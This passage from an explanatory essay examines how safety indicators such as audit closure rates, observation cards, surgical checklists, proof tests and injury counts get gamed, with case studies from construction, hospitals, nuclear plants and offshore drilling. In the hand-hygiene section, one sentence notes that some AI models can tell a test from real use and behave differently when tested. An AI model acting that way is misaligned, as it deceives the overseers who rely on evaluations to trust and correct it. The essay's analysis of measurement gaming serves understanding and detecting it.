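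Travers thinks companies choose poor measures partly because they have not agreed on what their safety work should achieve. Many sites use permits to control dangerous maintenance, yet he finds that the people who run these systems struggle to complete the sentence "we have a permit to work system in order to…". A site that hasn't settled this can count its permits but can't judge whether they are working, because it has no description of success, such as crews making every isolation listed on the permit before they open a pipe.

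A related weakness is that audits can miss serious problems in the first place. According to a summary that Peter Bateman posted on the forum of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, Ben Hutchinson, who has studied audits and their corrective actions with Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae, found that health and safety audits did not pick up the weak signals that warn of disaster. The audits provided reassurance more than they found serious problems. If that is generally true, a high closure rate could mislead even where staff make every repair properly. An auditor with a generic checklist will find an unsigned form more easily than a corroded pipe. At the plant in the example, staff could properly complete 100 actions about unsigned forms and accurately report a closure rate of 100 percent, but the pipe would be no safer. This would count as gaming only if someone had steered the auditors towards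 easy findings.

### Observation cards on a construction site

Targets can also change what people choose to report. Many construction companies ask workers to fill in a card when they see something unsafe, and treat the number of cards as a sign of how engaged people are with safety. *Problems with safety observation reporting* (Oswald, Sherratt and Smith, 2018) describes this practice on a British civil engineering project worth over £500 million, with an average of about 700 workers on site. Oswald spent three years with the project's health and safety team, attending its meetings, walking the site and reading its database of reports.

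The project began without targets for the number of cards. In March 2013, after the client and senior managers took an interest in the system, section heads started setting their own informal targets, and the number of reports jumped. Between then and July 2014, people submitted 3,956 reports, of which 2,128 described unsafe conditions, 697 described unsafe acts and 1,131 praised good practice. Senior managers received a summary with charts every two weeks, and sections did not want to look less active than other sections.

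The safety team learned little from all this information. Most reports fell into a few familiar categories, such as untidy work areas, missing protective equipment and work at height. One team member said they could have predicted the results from day one. Another complained about a batch of cards "not worth the paper they are written on" and thought some managers were chasing numbers. A worker said some managers used the reports as a league table.

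The cards also used up time that could have gone into safety. Someone had to collect them, correct their categories, type them in, chase managers about unresolved items and reply to the people who wrote them. This had become a full-time job, and a safety adviser thought the colleague who did most of the typing would have been more useful on site. The plant in the worked example lost proper repairs in a similar way, but here the burden fell on the safety team rather than the people trying to meet the target. One worker said the cards also gave people an excuse not to step in when they saw something dangerous, because they felt that writing it down was enough.

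Companies on the site also used the cards to attack each other, and 37 percent of the reports about unsafe acts identified a person by name, employer or vehicle registration. Some workers were afraid to hand a critical card to their supervisor, and worker safety representatives believed that supervisors threw the most negative ones away. One representative had searched the summaries for his own reports and couldn't find some of them, but Oswald and colleagues did not establish whether anyone had discarded them. If supervisors did throw cards away, a section could have submitted many cards while withholding the ones its managers most needed to read.

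The study is good evidence of how people responded to the targets, since Oswald was there to hear them talk about it. It can't show whether the site became more or less safe, because the researchers did not compare the cards with injury records. The targets were also not the only problem, since nobody on the project received specific training in making observations and there was no wider programme for acting on them. Some of the repetition would probably have occurred without any pressure, because a missing hard hat is easier to see than a bad management decision.

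### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Surgery is a more demanding test because researchers could compare a safety activity with deaths, which are hard to hide. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, which includes confirming the patient's identity. In a 2009 study of hospitals that introduced it, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. The health ministry in Ontario, Canada, then required hospitals to report how often they used a checklist, and from July 2010 it published the figures for each hospital.

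In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) examined whether the checklists improved patients' outcomes. At each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period that ended three months before the checklist was introduced with another that began three months after. There were 109,341 operations in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and existing illness, the type of operation and several other differences.

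Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Of the individual complications, only unplanned returns to the operating room became significantly less common, while deep vein thrombosis and ventilator use became more common. No hospital had a significant change in its death rate.

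The hospitals reported using a checklist in 92 percent of operations from April to June 2010, and after that the figure never dropped below 98 percent. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the 97 large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 percent. These figures and the data on deaths do not cover exactly the same months. Some hospitals had adopted the checklist as early as June 2008, so the months that the researchers studied there came before public reporting began. But 37 of the 101 hospitals adopted it in April 2010, and the second study period there started in July, when reported use was already at least 98 percent.

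The checklist may still have saved some lives. After adjustment, the odds of death in the second period were 0.91 times those in the first, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03, so the data fit anything from a one-fifth reduction in the odds to a slight increase. If the difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, it came to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Other researchers had combined three earlier before-and-after studies and found a 43 percent reduction in the risk of death, but this study makes an effect that large very unlikely.

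### Why so much activity might achieve so little

Ontario's hospitals may have overstated how often they used the checklist. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, typically judged whether the team had completed it, and the ministry published the hospital's score, so hospitals had both a motive and an opportunity to mark generously. The Hospitalist covered the figures under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it in full for only 39 percent of operations, according to Urbach and colleagues. The Dutch and Ontario figures may not measure the same thing, though, because Ontario's hospitals could count a checklist as used even if the team had skipped some items. None of this proves gaming, since nobody checked Ontario's records against what teams did in the operating room.

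Staff may also have reported their use honestly but used the checklist badly. A surgeon can read out all 19 items while the rest of the team is doing something else. Ontario did not require formal team training before public reporting began, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special effort to introduce the checklist. Apart from the original WHO study, the studies that found large benefits had combined a checklist with extensive team training, or had used much longer checklists that covered the patient's whole stay. At the Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed every item, but Urbach and colleagues suspect that differences between the patients explain much of this contrast. Staff may well leave a checklist unfinished because the patient is already in serious trouble.

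The checklist itself may also do less than its supporters believed. Most of the early evidence came from before-and-after studies at hospitals that knew they were taking part in research, and people often work more carefully when someone is studying them. By 2014 no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Selective publication could also have exaggerated the benefits. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have appeared to work consistently. Urbach and colleagues also found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and might have been keener on it, had no better results than those that adopted it late. This counts a little against the idea that half-hearted use was the whole problem, though the date of adoption is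 a crude guide to enthusiasm.

An observer in the operating room could help distinguish these explanations. If the records showed a complete checklist when the team had skipped half of it, the reported figures would be wrong, through gaming or carelessness. If teams went through every item but ignored the answers, they would need better training. If teams used the checklist well and patients still did no better, the hospital would have reason to look for a different safeguard. The published percentage would be close to 100 in all three cases, so it would not be reliable evidence of safe surgery.

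Without such observations, poor implementation and a checklist that works less well than believed seem at least as likely as gaming. Ontario still matters to anyone who wants to use activity as evidence of safety, because nearly every hospital in a large system reported almost perfect scores without a clear improvement in the most important outcome.

### When more activity does go with fewer injuries

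Other researchers have found that activity measures can be informative. Salas and Hallowell (2016) found that leading indicators predicted later injuries. Oswald and colleagues criticise the cards but cite several studies in which observation programmes reduced accidents, including one that followed companies for five years. Besides collecting cards, managers in those programmes used accident and near-miss records to choose which behaviours to look for, trained the observers, and regularly told workers the results. Even so, HSE reported in 2008 that there was little firm evidence that such programmes had worked on large British construction sites.

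A measure that predicts safety well may stop doing so once it becomes a target. Where nobody's pay depends on the number of inspections, sites that inspect more may well be better run in other ways too, so the count reflects the quality of management. If head office then demands 50 inspections a month from every site, the badly run sites will also produce 50. The count will no longer distinguish them from the well-run sites, even though the original finding was correct.

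Lingard and colleagues (2017) found that safety activity can follow injuries as well as precede them, as would happen if managers ordered more talks and inspections after an accident. An analyst who compared monthly activity with monthly injuries might therefore find the most activity in the months with the most injuries, and conclude that talks are useless or even harmful.

It is also easy to credit an activity with a fall in injuries that would have happened anyway. A site that averages one injury a month will sometimes have three by chance. If the manager then doubles the number of toolbox talks, injuries will probably fall the next month because three was unusually high, and the talks will appear to have worked. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to compare the site with similar ones that had a bad month and did not add talks, or decide when to add talks without looking at the injury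 figures.

Under-reporting is a further complication when the outcome is a recorded injury rate. A manager under pressure to look good on safety may push staff to complete more inspections and discourage them from reporting sprains. Sites with more inspections would then record fewer injuries even if just as many people got hurt. The Ontario study avoids this problem because it mainly measured deaths.

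### Scoring the quality of the work

The obvious response is to measure how well staff do the work, and some companies have begun to. In the survey by Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 21 of the 72 companies measured the quality of their safety activities, while 34 measured the quantity. The quality measures most often covered pre-job briefs, in which a crew discusses the hazards before starting work. The research alliance that ran the survey publishes scorecards for assessing these briefs, safety observations and managers' site visits, but only nine companies said they used them. Companies that didn't use the scorecards most often said they already had a system for collecting similar information.

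One company that scored its briefs systematically found an average quality of 65 percent. Crews were often weak at planning for an emergency rescue, identifying all the hazards, and making it clear that anyone could stop the job. A simple count would have recorded every brief as a completed safety activity, and managers would not have known what to improve.

Quality checks do not need to cover every task. At the plant in the worked example, an engineer could pick ten of the 98 closed actions at random and inspect the machines. On average, four of the ten would have weak fixes, and the chance of finding none would be less than half a percent. Weak fixes are far easier to detect than missing injury reports because someone can inspect the machine, while an unreported injury may leave no trace at the site. The engineer needs to know what a proper repair looks like and should not work for the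 manager whose closure rate is in question.

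## How tests of safety controls can be flattered

An engineer's inspection of a random sample of closed repairs is a test measure (type B), which HSE's guide treats sometimes as leading and sometimes as lagging. Tests avoid the main problems with injury counts and activity counts, but people can still improve the results without making anything safer.

### Why tests are attractive

Unlike accidents, tests can be run as often as someone chooses. The Gulf of Mexico had 39 blowouts in the 15 years to 2006, Hopkins notes in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the CSB's inquiry into the 2010 Macondo oil well disaster. Two or three a year is too few to show whether drilling is getting safer. When accidents are this rare, he advises identifying the controls that should prevent them and measuring how well each one works, for example whether pressure relief valves open when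 they should.

A test also doesn't depend on anyone volunteering bad news. If an alarm fails to sound in operation, perhaps nobody will notice, but a technician who triggers it in a test knows it should sound and can tell whether it works.

### Proof tests, drills and site assessments

Much safety equipment sits idle until an emergency, so a fault can stay hidden for months. A proof test is a periodic check that makes the device do its job. A technician might imitate the signal for a high liquid level and see whether the alarm sounds. The results also give an estimate of how likely an alarm is to be dead when someone needs it. If alarms fail at random moments and technicians test them once a year, an alarm that fails stays dead for half a year on average. So

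average chance that an alarm is dead ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

At the site where 19 of 190 alarms failed their annual test, the failure rate is 10 percent a year, and the chance that a given alarm isn't working at a random moment is about 5 percent. Testing twice a year would cut that chance to 2.5 percent. Both estimates assume that the test finds every fault and that technicians repair what they find.

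Other controls depend on people. The weight of drilling fluid normally keeps oil and gas out of a well while a crew drills it. Drillers call an unplanned inflow a kick, and if they don't recognise it and close the well in time, it can become a blowout. On the night of the Macondo blowout, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig took about 40 minutes to recognise the kick. A little over a month earlier, another kick on the same rig had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes. According to Hopkins, BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, ran unannounced drills, perhaps once a week, in which they simulated a kick and timed the crew's response. He suggests using these times as an indicator for each rig. (Staged incidents can also help to estimate how many real ones go unreported.)

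High-energy control assessments are a newer kind of test, used mainly in construction. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, define the score as the percentage of high-energy hazards that have a "direct control". A hazard is high-energy if it involves more than 1,500 joules, roughly the energy of a 75-kilogram person falling two metres, because contact with that much energy will most likely kill or seriously injure someone. A direct control has to meet three conditions:

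- It targets that particular hazard.
- It removes the energy or brings it below 1,500 joules, provided people install, check and use it properly.
- It still works if somebody makes a mistake during the job.

A machine guard can qualify, but a warning sign or a training course can't.

In the worked example, a crew uses lifting equipment to install a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards. Five have direct controls, including a power line that is switched off during nearby work, but the other four, including the suspended load, have none. The score is 5 ÷ 9, or 56 percent.

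Nine hazards are too few to judge a company by, since the 95 percent interval for that score runs from about 27 to 81 percent. But a company that makes 100 site observations a month could assess more than 1,000 hazards a year. That would narrow the range to about three percentage points either way if the hazards were independent. (They aren't entirely, because hazards on one site share a crew and a supervisor, so the real range would be wider.)

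Oguz Erkal and Hallowell describe the score as neither leading nor lagging, because it measures a result of safety work, but before anyone gets hurt. When they proposed it, nobody had tested whether it predicts injuries.

### Servicing equipment before its test

The simplest way to improve a test result is to fix the equipment first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "preconditioning" for altering or adjusting equipment before a required test, and its *Maintenance* (1998) gives inspectors guidance on the practice. Preconditioning is unacceptable if it changes how the equipment performs and so produces a pass. The NRC expects operators to test equipment "as found", in the state it would have been in if an emergency had occurred instead of the test.

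The guidance describes several violations. One plant's procedures included inspecting, cleaning and lubricating circuit breakers before the as-found test. Staff at another plant lubricated the stems of four safety valves before timing how quickly the valves moved.

A less obvious case involved heat exchanger valves arranged in pairs, with a single switch that opened both. Technicians turned the switch and timed valve A, closed both valves, then turned the switch again and timed valve B. Valve B had therefore always just moved when they timed it. If it tended to stick after standing still for three months, the first movement could free it and the test would miss the problem, even if nobody intended it to.

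Scheduling can also flatter test results. To shorten a shutdown, some operators serviced equipment and then ran a single test as both the post-maintenance check and the periodic safety test. The NRC notes that such a test gives a baseline for the future but does not show that the equipment would have worked during the preceding interval.

Suppose technicians at the site with 190 tested alarms clean each alarm's sensor before the test, and this fixes 15 of the 19 that were not working. The test would then record 4 failures instead of 19.

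| | Tested as found | Cleaned first |
|---|---|---|
| Dead alarms when technicians arrive | 19 | 19 |
| Failures recorded | 19 | 4 |
| Recorded failure rate | 10% | 2% |
| Estimated chance that an alarm is dead | 5% | 1% |
| Working alarms after repairs | 190 | 190 |

All the alarms work by the end in both cases, so the cleaning does no direct harm. But managers don't learn that alarms were not working about 5 percent of the time. If they believe the figure is 1 percent, they have little reason to test more often or find out why the sensors get dirty.

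Some maintenance before a test is legitimate, since pumps need venting and valves need lubricating at some point. The NRC gives inspectors five questions, including whether the equipment would have failed without the work and whether staff routinely do the work just before the test. A plant may vent gas from a pump every week if it tests the pump at random times between ventings. If staff vent the pump immediately before a test, they need a technical evaluation showing that the gas they removed would not have affected the pump. If they removed too much gas to show this, they have to assess whether the pump would have worked before they vented it.

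### Easy items, warnings and repeat tests

Site assessments can be gamed in the same way, so Oguz Erkal and Hallowell record conditions before anyone corrects them. In their example, a hard barricade was the only feasible direct control for each of the four uncontrolled hazards. If a supervisor had heard about the visit and put up barricades that morning, the score would have been 100 percent, even if the crew took them down afterward.

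The observer can also raise the score by leaving things out. Two of the four uncontrolled hazards came from moving vehicles. An observer who looked only at the lifting work would have missed those two and scored the site at 5 out of 7, or 71 percent. Visiting the best crew, or on a day without difficult work, would also raise the score. Every entry on the form would be true, so an auditor who checked them would find nothing wrong.

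Who does the assessing therefore matters. In the 2025 survey by Oguz Erkal and colleagues, 26 percent of the 72 companies had a programme of high-energy control assessments, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The data came mainly from first-line supervisors and safety staff, and supervisors may be assessing controls they are responsible for. Several companies collected the observations but chose not to use the score because they feared that targets would spoil the data. Some set targets for collecting the assessments, which turns a test measure back into an activity measure.

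The most obvious way to flatter a drill is to warn the driller beforehand. A rig manager could also hold the drill at a quiet time of day or simulate an unusually obvious kick. These are possibilities, not findings about BP or Transocean. But if crews on the Deepwater Horizon did have weekly drills, the drills did not stop them from missing two real kicks for more than half an hour.

Another method is to repeat a failed test until the equipment passes, and then record only the pass. Suppose a sticky valve opens on 60 percent of attempts. The chance that it opens at least once in k attempts is

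1 − 0.4^k

which comes to 94 percent for three attempts. In an emergency the first attempt may be the only one that matters.

Banning repeat tests would be too strict, because the measuring instrument is sometimes at fault. Staff can instead record every attempt and count the first one unless they can show that it was invalid. They should be as ready to question a pass as a failure. NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), the current inspection procedure, tells inspectors to follow up when an instrument fails its calibration check and to see whether the plant has reviewed every test that relied on it.

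### Hand hygiene with and without an observer

Unlike a valve, people and some AI models can tell a test from an emergency, and they may behave differently during the test. Researchers call it the Hawthorne effect when people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. Hospitals have measured this effect unusually well. They have long sent auditors onto wards to check whether staff clean their hands, and electronic dispensers can now record hand cleaning when the auditors are elsewhere.

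In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) studied two organ transplant wards over eight months. An electronic system recorded each use of a hand sanitiser dispenser and tracked where the auditors were. Staff used the dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour. In three comparison groups the rates were 1.48, 1.07 and 1.50, according to Hartmann Science Center's summary of the study. The increase came after the auditors arrived, so they are unlikely to have simply picked busy times. Srigley and colleagues concluded that the effect casts doubt on hospitals' published compliance rates.

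The dispensers counted how often staff cleaned their hands, but not how often they should have, so a threefold increase in use doesn't mean that compliance tripled. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* covers an intensive care unit in São Paulo where sensors also detected when staff should have cleaned their hands. In two phases, human observers recorded compliance of 56 and 65 percent, and the electronic system's figures were within six percentage points of theirs. With no observer present, the system recorded 40 percent. The observers counted fairly accurately, but staff behaved differently in front of them. The system also ran all day and night, which may explain some of the gap.

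Recorded compliance may also depend on who is watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit where a trained student openly observed staff and recorded 70 percent compliance. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80 to 85 percent there over the years. Staff may have tried harder for the specialist, or the specialist may have scored them more generously.

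Dispenser use in the German unit averaged 3.9 times per patient per hour during the student's visits and 2.6 times on days without a visit. Use returned to its usual level as soon as the student left. Rahe and colleagues estimated true compliance at about 53 percent, based on a 24 percent reduction in dispenser use. But a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a 33 percent reduction, which would put true compliance nearer 47 percent.

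Staff evidently knew how to clean their hands properly, so the researchers doubt that more training would help. An announced test can show what people are able to do, which is worth knowing about a drilling crew or a new nurse. The tester has to measure them when they aren't expecting it to learn what they usually do.

### Conditions for a trustworthy test

Surprise tests give people no chance to prepare. At a hospital in Taiwan, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) found 78 percent hand hygiene compliance with open observers and 55 percent with covert ones (*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*). Covert observation takes some planning. In the trial described in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers had a cover story and worked through a list of rooms in turn. They stayed no longer than 15 minutes because earlier work had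 found that compliance tends to rise after about that time.

Tests are also hard to keep secret for long. Hospital staff interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse who spotted the auditors and went into a room to tell colleagues to wash their hands. Student observers went unrecognised for about a month. Unannounced drills on an oil rig carry the further risk that a crew used to them will mistake a real kick for a drill.

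Random selection stops people from choosing items they expect to pass, but it needs a complete list to draw from. A plant has such a list for its alarms. A construction company doesn't have one for hazards that change every day, though it can still choose crews, dates and times at random. Stronger claims need more tests. By the 3/n rule for clean records, it takes about 300 random tests without a failure to show that fewer than 1 percent of alarms fail.

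NRC inspectors favour equipment that matters most to safety, including systems with no backup and equipment with recent problems, rather than choosing at random. This is probably a better way to find faults in a limited time, but the failure rate in such a sample can't be used as the rate for the whole plant. An operator that wants both to find faults and to estimate the plant's failure rate can draw one targeted sample and one random sample, and report them separately.

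Recording the state as first found takes little effort, because the tester only has to write down what is there before anyone touches it. But sometimes it would be dangerous to delay action in order to record it. A site observer who sees a worker under an unsecured load should step in at once and fill in the form afterwards. Testing equipment as found can also damage it. One make of emergency diesel generator tended to collect water in its cylinders, which could damage the engine when it started. The NRC allows operators to turn the engine over to expel the water before a limited number of planned starts each year, but they still have to make some starts without doing so. Frequent testing also causes wear, as the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, argues in *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. The institute has an interest in fewer tests, but its point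 is reasonable, and wear limits how far a plant can reduce hidden failures by testing more often.

An independent tester has less reason to want a pass. At most American nuclear sites, the NRC plans for 34 to 47 inspection samples of this kind a year, which take 181 to 207 hours in total, or about four to five hours each. In that time, the inspectors mostly watch the plant's own staff run tests, or they read the results. A separate team to run the tests would cost more. Outsiders also need to know the work well enough to recognise a bad control. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell want a knowledgeable professional to make their assessments, and they leave methods for independent validation to future work.

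Using independent testers can also make a test less of a surprise, because staff notice a stranger. Automatic recording avoids this problem where it is possible. Drilling rigs already record the data needed to work out how long a crew took to respond to a real kick, and Hopkins considers that time a fairly robust indicator for a company or for the whole industry. A company could compare it with the response times in its drills. If crews respond within five minutes in drills but take half an hour to respond to real kicks, the drills are too easy or the crews know when to expect a drill.

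## Which kind is easier to game

People can game all three types of measure, but some more easily than others. Hopkins argues in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that activity measures deserve the most suspicion, because people can inflate them without lying.

### The honesty argument

A manager who cuts a two-day course to half a day can still truthfully report how many people attended. Someone who wants to lower a count of failures usually has to leave out a failure they know about, which takes some dishonesty, and many people won't do that. Hopkins therefore calls activity measures "inherently dubious" as a basis for pay and thinks failure rates, particularly those of equipment, are harder to manipulate this way.

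Gaming that requires lying is also more likely to be exposed, because people who know about the lie may object. At Network Rail, people rang the confidential phone line about unreported injuries, but few would call to say that a training course had become shorter. The manager who shortened it may believe that half a day is enough. If that's right, the change improved efficiency and wasn't gaming. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to find out what people had learned.

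Hopkins has another reason to prefer failures in use (type C). When a control fails in operation, a possible accident has already got past at least one barrier, so the plant has come closer to disaster. He imagines coal mines with a terrible death rate that respond by carrying out more safety audits. If miners kept dying at the same rate, nobody would believe that safety had improved. He advises companies to count failures in use wherever they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Where they don't, he says a company should move back along the chain of causes only as far as needed to find something it can count.

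He doesn't want companies to abandon activity measures. He wants them to take "extreme care" before tying such measures to bonuses.

### Lying under pressure

Under-reporting at Network Rail is a problem for Hopkins's argument. RSSB concluded that most of it was deliberate. Workers' fear of losing shifts or contracts outweighed any reluctance to be dishonest, so the need to lie is a weak safeguard when workers are afraid.

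The case doesn't fully refute his claim, which is strongest for equipment. An injured person is the first to know about the injury and may have good reason to keep quiet. A technician who finds a stuck relief valve is less likely to suffer for reporting it, though a site target for valve failures could change that.

Some of the understatement at Network Rail also involved no lying. Some managers misunderstood the rules, and in a borderline case a manager can choose the convenient classification in good conscience, much as a trainer can shorten a course. Hopkins accepts this in his later paper on offshore drilling. He writes that the simplest way to manage a number is to discourage reporting, but that people also play "clever classification games", for example with lost-time injuries.

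Gaming an activity measure can also be dishonest. Staff at Texas City ticked off start-up steps that they had not carried out. So people can game both activity and failure measures honestly or dishonestly. A lot depends on how much judgement goes into recording the event. Even a fire needs a definition, as the Baker panel recognised. Without one, a manager could honestly fail to count soot on the inside of a distillation tower. The panel's list, which Hopkins reproduces, includes that soot and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but leaves out a fire in an office rubbish bin.

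### Kicks and gas releases

Two events from the oil industry show how much the choice of event matters, because both are failures in use but one is much easier to understate than the other.

When gas escapes from a pipe, nobody can weigh it afterwards. Engineers estimate the weight from the pressure, the size of the hole and how long the leak lasted, and Hopkins points out that each of these is itself an estimate. Under the API scale, a release of flammable gas belongs in Tier 1, the most serious, if it exceeds 500 kilograms, and in Tier 2 if it exceeds 50. Suppose the engineers' first estimate is 600 kilograms. At high pressure, the flow through a hole is roughly proportional to the pressure and to the area of the hole, and the area depends on the square of the diameter. If the engineers lower the pressure, the diameter and the duration by 10 percent each, the estimate becomes

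600 × 0.9 × 0.9² × 0.9 ≈ 394 kilograms

and the release drops to Tier 2. An investigator would struggle to prove any of the three figures wrong.

Hopkins considers the number of kicks in a well a reasonably robust indicator because a kick is a fairly unambiguous event that is "not easily suppressed". A rig's instruments record the relevant data automatically, and investigators could later work out that the Deepwater Horizon's crew should have recognised the first of their two missed kicks much sooner.

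This is Hopkins's judgement, though, and he gives no figures on how completely companies report kicks. When he wrote, Norway and Australia required companies to report kicks to the regulator, but the United States did not. If a manager's bonus depended on the count, a crew might be tempted to log a small kick as "ballooning", which can look similar but happens when drilling fluid that has seeped into the surrounding rock flows back into the well. A company could also lower its count by drilling easier wells. Hopkins suggests adjusting for this with the Dodson Mechanical Risk Index, which grades wells into five levels of complexity using features such as water depth and the amount of salt the well passes through.

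An indicator that is hard to game is still useless if it measures the wrong thing. Some wells release gas continually during drilling, particularly through shale, and a witness from the Deepwater Horizon said the gas alerts came so often that he had become "somewhat immune" to them. This gas can be dangerous on a rig, but it is not a sign of a coming blowout. Even a count of these releases that nobody had manipulated would be a poor measure of the risk of a blowout like the one that destroyed the rig.

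Automatic recording can produce useful indicators from smaller deviations too. Travers gives the example of filling a tank, which succeeds if the liquid stays at the planned level. He would count any rise above that level as a failure, even if it never reached the alarm, because the filling system is supposed to work without relying on alarms. Instruments can log such events and display them in real time, so nobody has to report them. An operator could still cut the count by raising the planned level, but a company that records changes to its operating limits could see this.

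Travers classes these events as lagging indicators. He thinks well-chosen lagging indicators are at least as useful as many of the leading ones now in use, and admits that this "may sound like heresy" in his field. He objects to leading indicators mainly because companies eager to have some end up measuring obscure things with little connection to a major accident. Gaming would make this problem worse, but he would object even if everyone were honest.

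### The three types compared

The table shows how people typically game each type of measure. The entries are judgements based on the cases described so far, which come from different industries, and some indicators will be exceptions.

| | A: activity | B: test | C: failure in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical method | Shorten a course or make a weak repair | Service equipment just before its test | Hide an injury or classify it as less serious |
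| Who has to cooperate | Often only the manager who organises the work | The technician, and sometimes the crew under test | The injured person, witnesses and a supervisor, or only the person who classifies the case |
| Does it take a lie? | Usually not | Not to service equipment first, but yes to discard a failed test | Usually yes to hide an event, often not to reclassify one |
| Who records the result | Usually the people who did the work | The tester, who may be independent | Usually the site that would look bad, sometimes an instrument |
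| Does it leave a trace? | Often, since anyone can inspect a repair or look up the length of a course | Sometimes, in maintenance logs | Sometimes, in clinic records or instrument data |
| When it can come to light | At the next check on the quality of the work | At the next surprise test | Perhaps years later, when someone pools the figures |

Activity measures appear to be the easiest to game, as Hopkins argued, but they are also among the easiest to check, because an inspector can still find a poor repair on the machine later. A company willing to inspect the work could therefore have more reason to trust its activity measures than its injury rate.

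Hiding an injury can require several people to cooperate, but that protects against gaming less than it seems to. Nobody at Network Rail had to organise the silence, because the injured worker, the supervisor and the contractor could each have a separate reason to say nothing. Their silence would have been much less reliable if one of them had stood to gain from speaking up.

A company or regulator can more easily change who records the result. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries*, describes an attempt at this from his experience as a British offshore regulator. HSE's inspectors wanted to compare companies' backlogs of safety-critical maintenance, but they could not always do so directly because companies calculated their backlogs differently. The industry then agreed to share figures on a common basis for oil and gas leaks, maintenance backlogs and the number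 of overdue findings from independent verifiers. British law required these verifiers to come from outside the company and to check that safety-critical equipment was fit for use. A common definition gives companies less room to choose a calculation that makes them look better. However, it also lets them see who is worst, which gives the worst performers a stronger reason to look for such a calculation.

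### The case for leading indicators

The Baker panel preferred leading indicators for reasons unrelated to gaming. It reasoned that a company that waits for accidents before making corrections will have accidents. HSE's guide similarly calls a switch of emphasis towards leading indicators "an important step forward". BP's internal investigation of the Texas City explosion, led by John Mogford, also recommended leading indicators, "or at least lagging indicators of relevant, more frequent incidents", because catastrophic accidents are rare. That qualification brings Mogford's position close to Hopkins's.

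The argument from timing is sound but incomplete. A refinery can't learn to prevent explosions by counting its own. But the panel also recommended that a significant part of refinery managers' pay should depend on process safety indicators, and Hopkins remarks that the panel seems unaware of how easily people can inflate activity measures. Combining the two recommendations is riskier than following either one alone, because managers would be paid according to numbers they could improve by doing the work less well.

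In 2009, *Safety Science* published Hopkins's paper along with more than 20 contributions from researchers and practitioners. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, sorts the replies into two groups. Writers in the first, including Patrick Hudson, kept the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant. Those in the second wanted to discuss something else. Gerard Zwetsloot, for instance, focused on whether indicators help an organisation learn.

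Andrew Hale and several others held that the same indicator can be leading or lagging depending on how people use it. Mazri agrees, adding that one number can be leading for one department and lagging for another. The incentive to game a number also depends on its use. A planner who uses the list of overdue repairs to schedule next week's work wants it to be complete, while a manager whose bonus depends on its length would like it to be short.

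Kathryn Mearns asked in her reply whether anyone can show that leading indicators are connected to lagging ones. If a manager spends money on improving a leading indicator, safety outcomes should eventually improve. This standard is hard to meet, but without evidence that more audits go with fewer failures, a rise in audits is as consistent with gaming as with progress.

Few indicators of major accident risk seem to meet the standard. Bellamy and Sol (2012), in *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, written for the Dutch public health institute RIVM, reported that researchers had not yet found significant quantitative relationships between safety metrics and major accidents. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process safety indicators, how solid is the concept?*, called the relationship between indicators and the way accidents develop "far from perfect". Counting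 smaller events instead of disasters does not fully solve this. Mazri, citing Hudson, notes that nobody has proved that minor process incidents occur in any fixed proportion to major ones.

Major accidents are so rare that even a good leading indicator would be unlikely to pass this test, so it would be unfair to dismiss leading indicators for failing it. Mazri thinks HSE's approach avoids the problem by pairing each activity with the control it is meant to support. A company could compare the share of alarm tests done on time with the number of alarms that fail in use, without waiting for an explosion. If on-time tests rose from 80 to 98 percent and alarms kept failing just as often, the extra tests would have achieved little, whether or not anyone had been gaming them.

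### A model of distortion and noise

Hopkins worries that people will distort a measure, and Mogford worries that serious events are too rare to measure. Economists have a model that includes both problems. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who divides their effort between tasks, some harder to measure than others. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, George Baker (2002), who had no part in the Baker panel, studied a version in which the employer bases pay on a single imperfect measure.

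Suppose a site manager can put effort into controlling hazards (a₁) or into making the number look better (a₂). The effort costs the manager (a₁² + a₂²) ÷ 2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. Three more quantities describe the situation:

- f = (f₁, f₂) is how much each kind of effort is really worth to the employer.
- g = (g₁, g₂) is how much each kind of effort raises the measure.
- s² is the variance of the random noise in the measure, and r is how much the manager dislikes risk.

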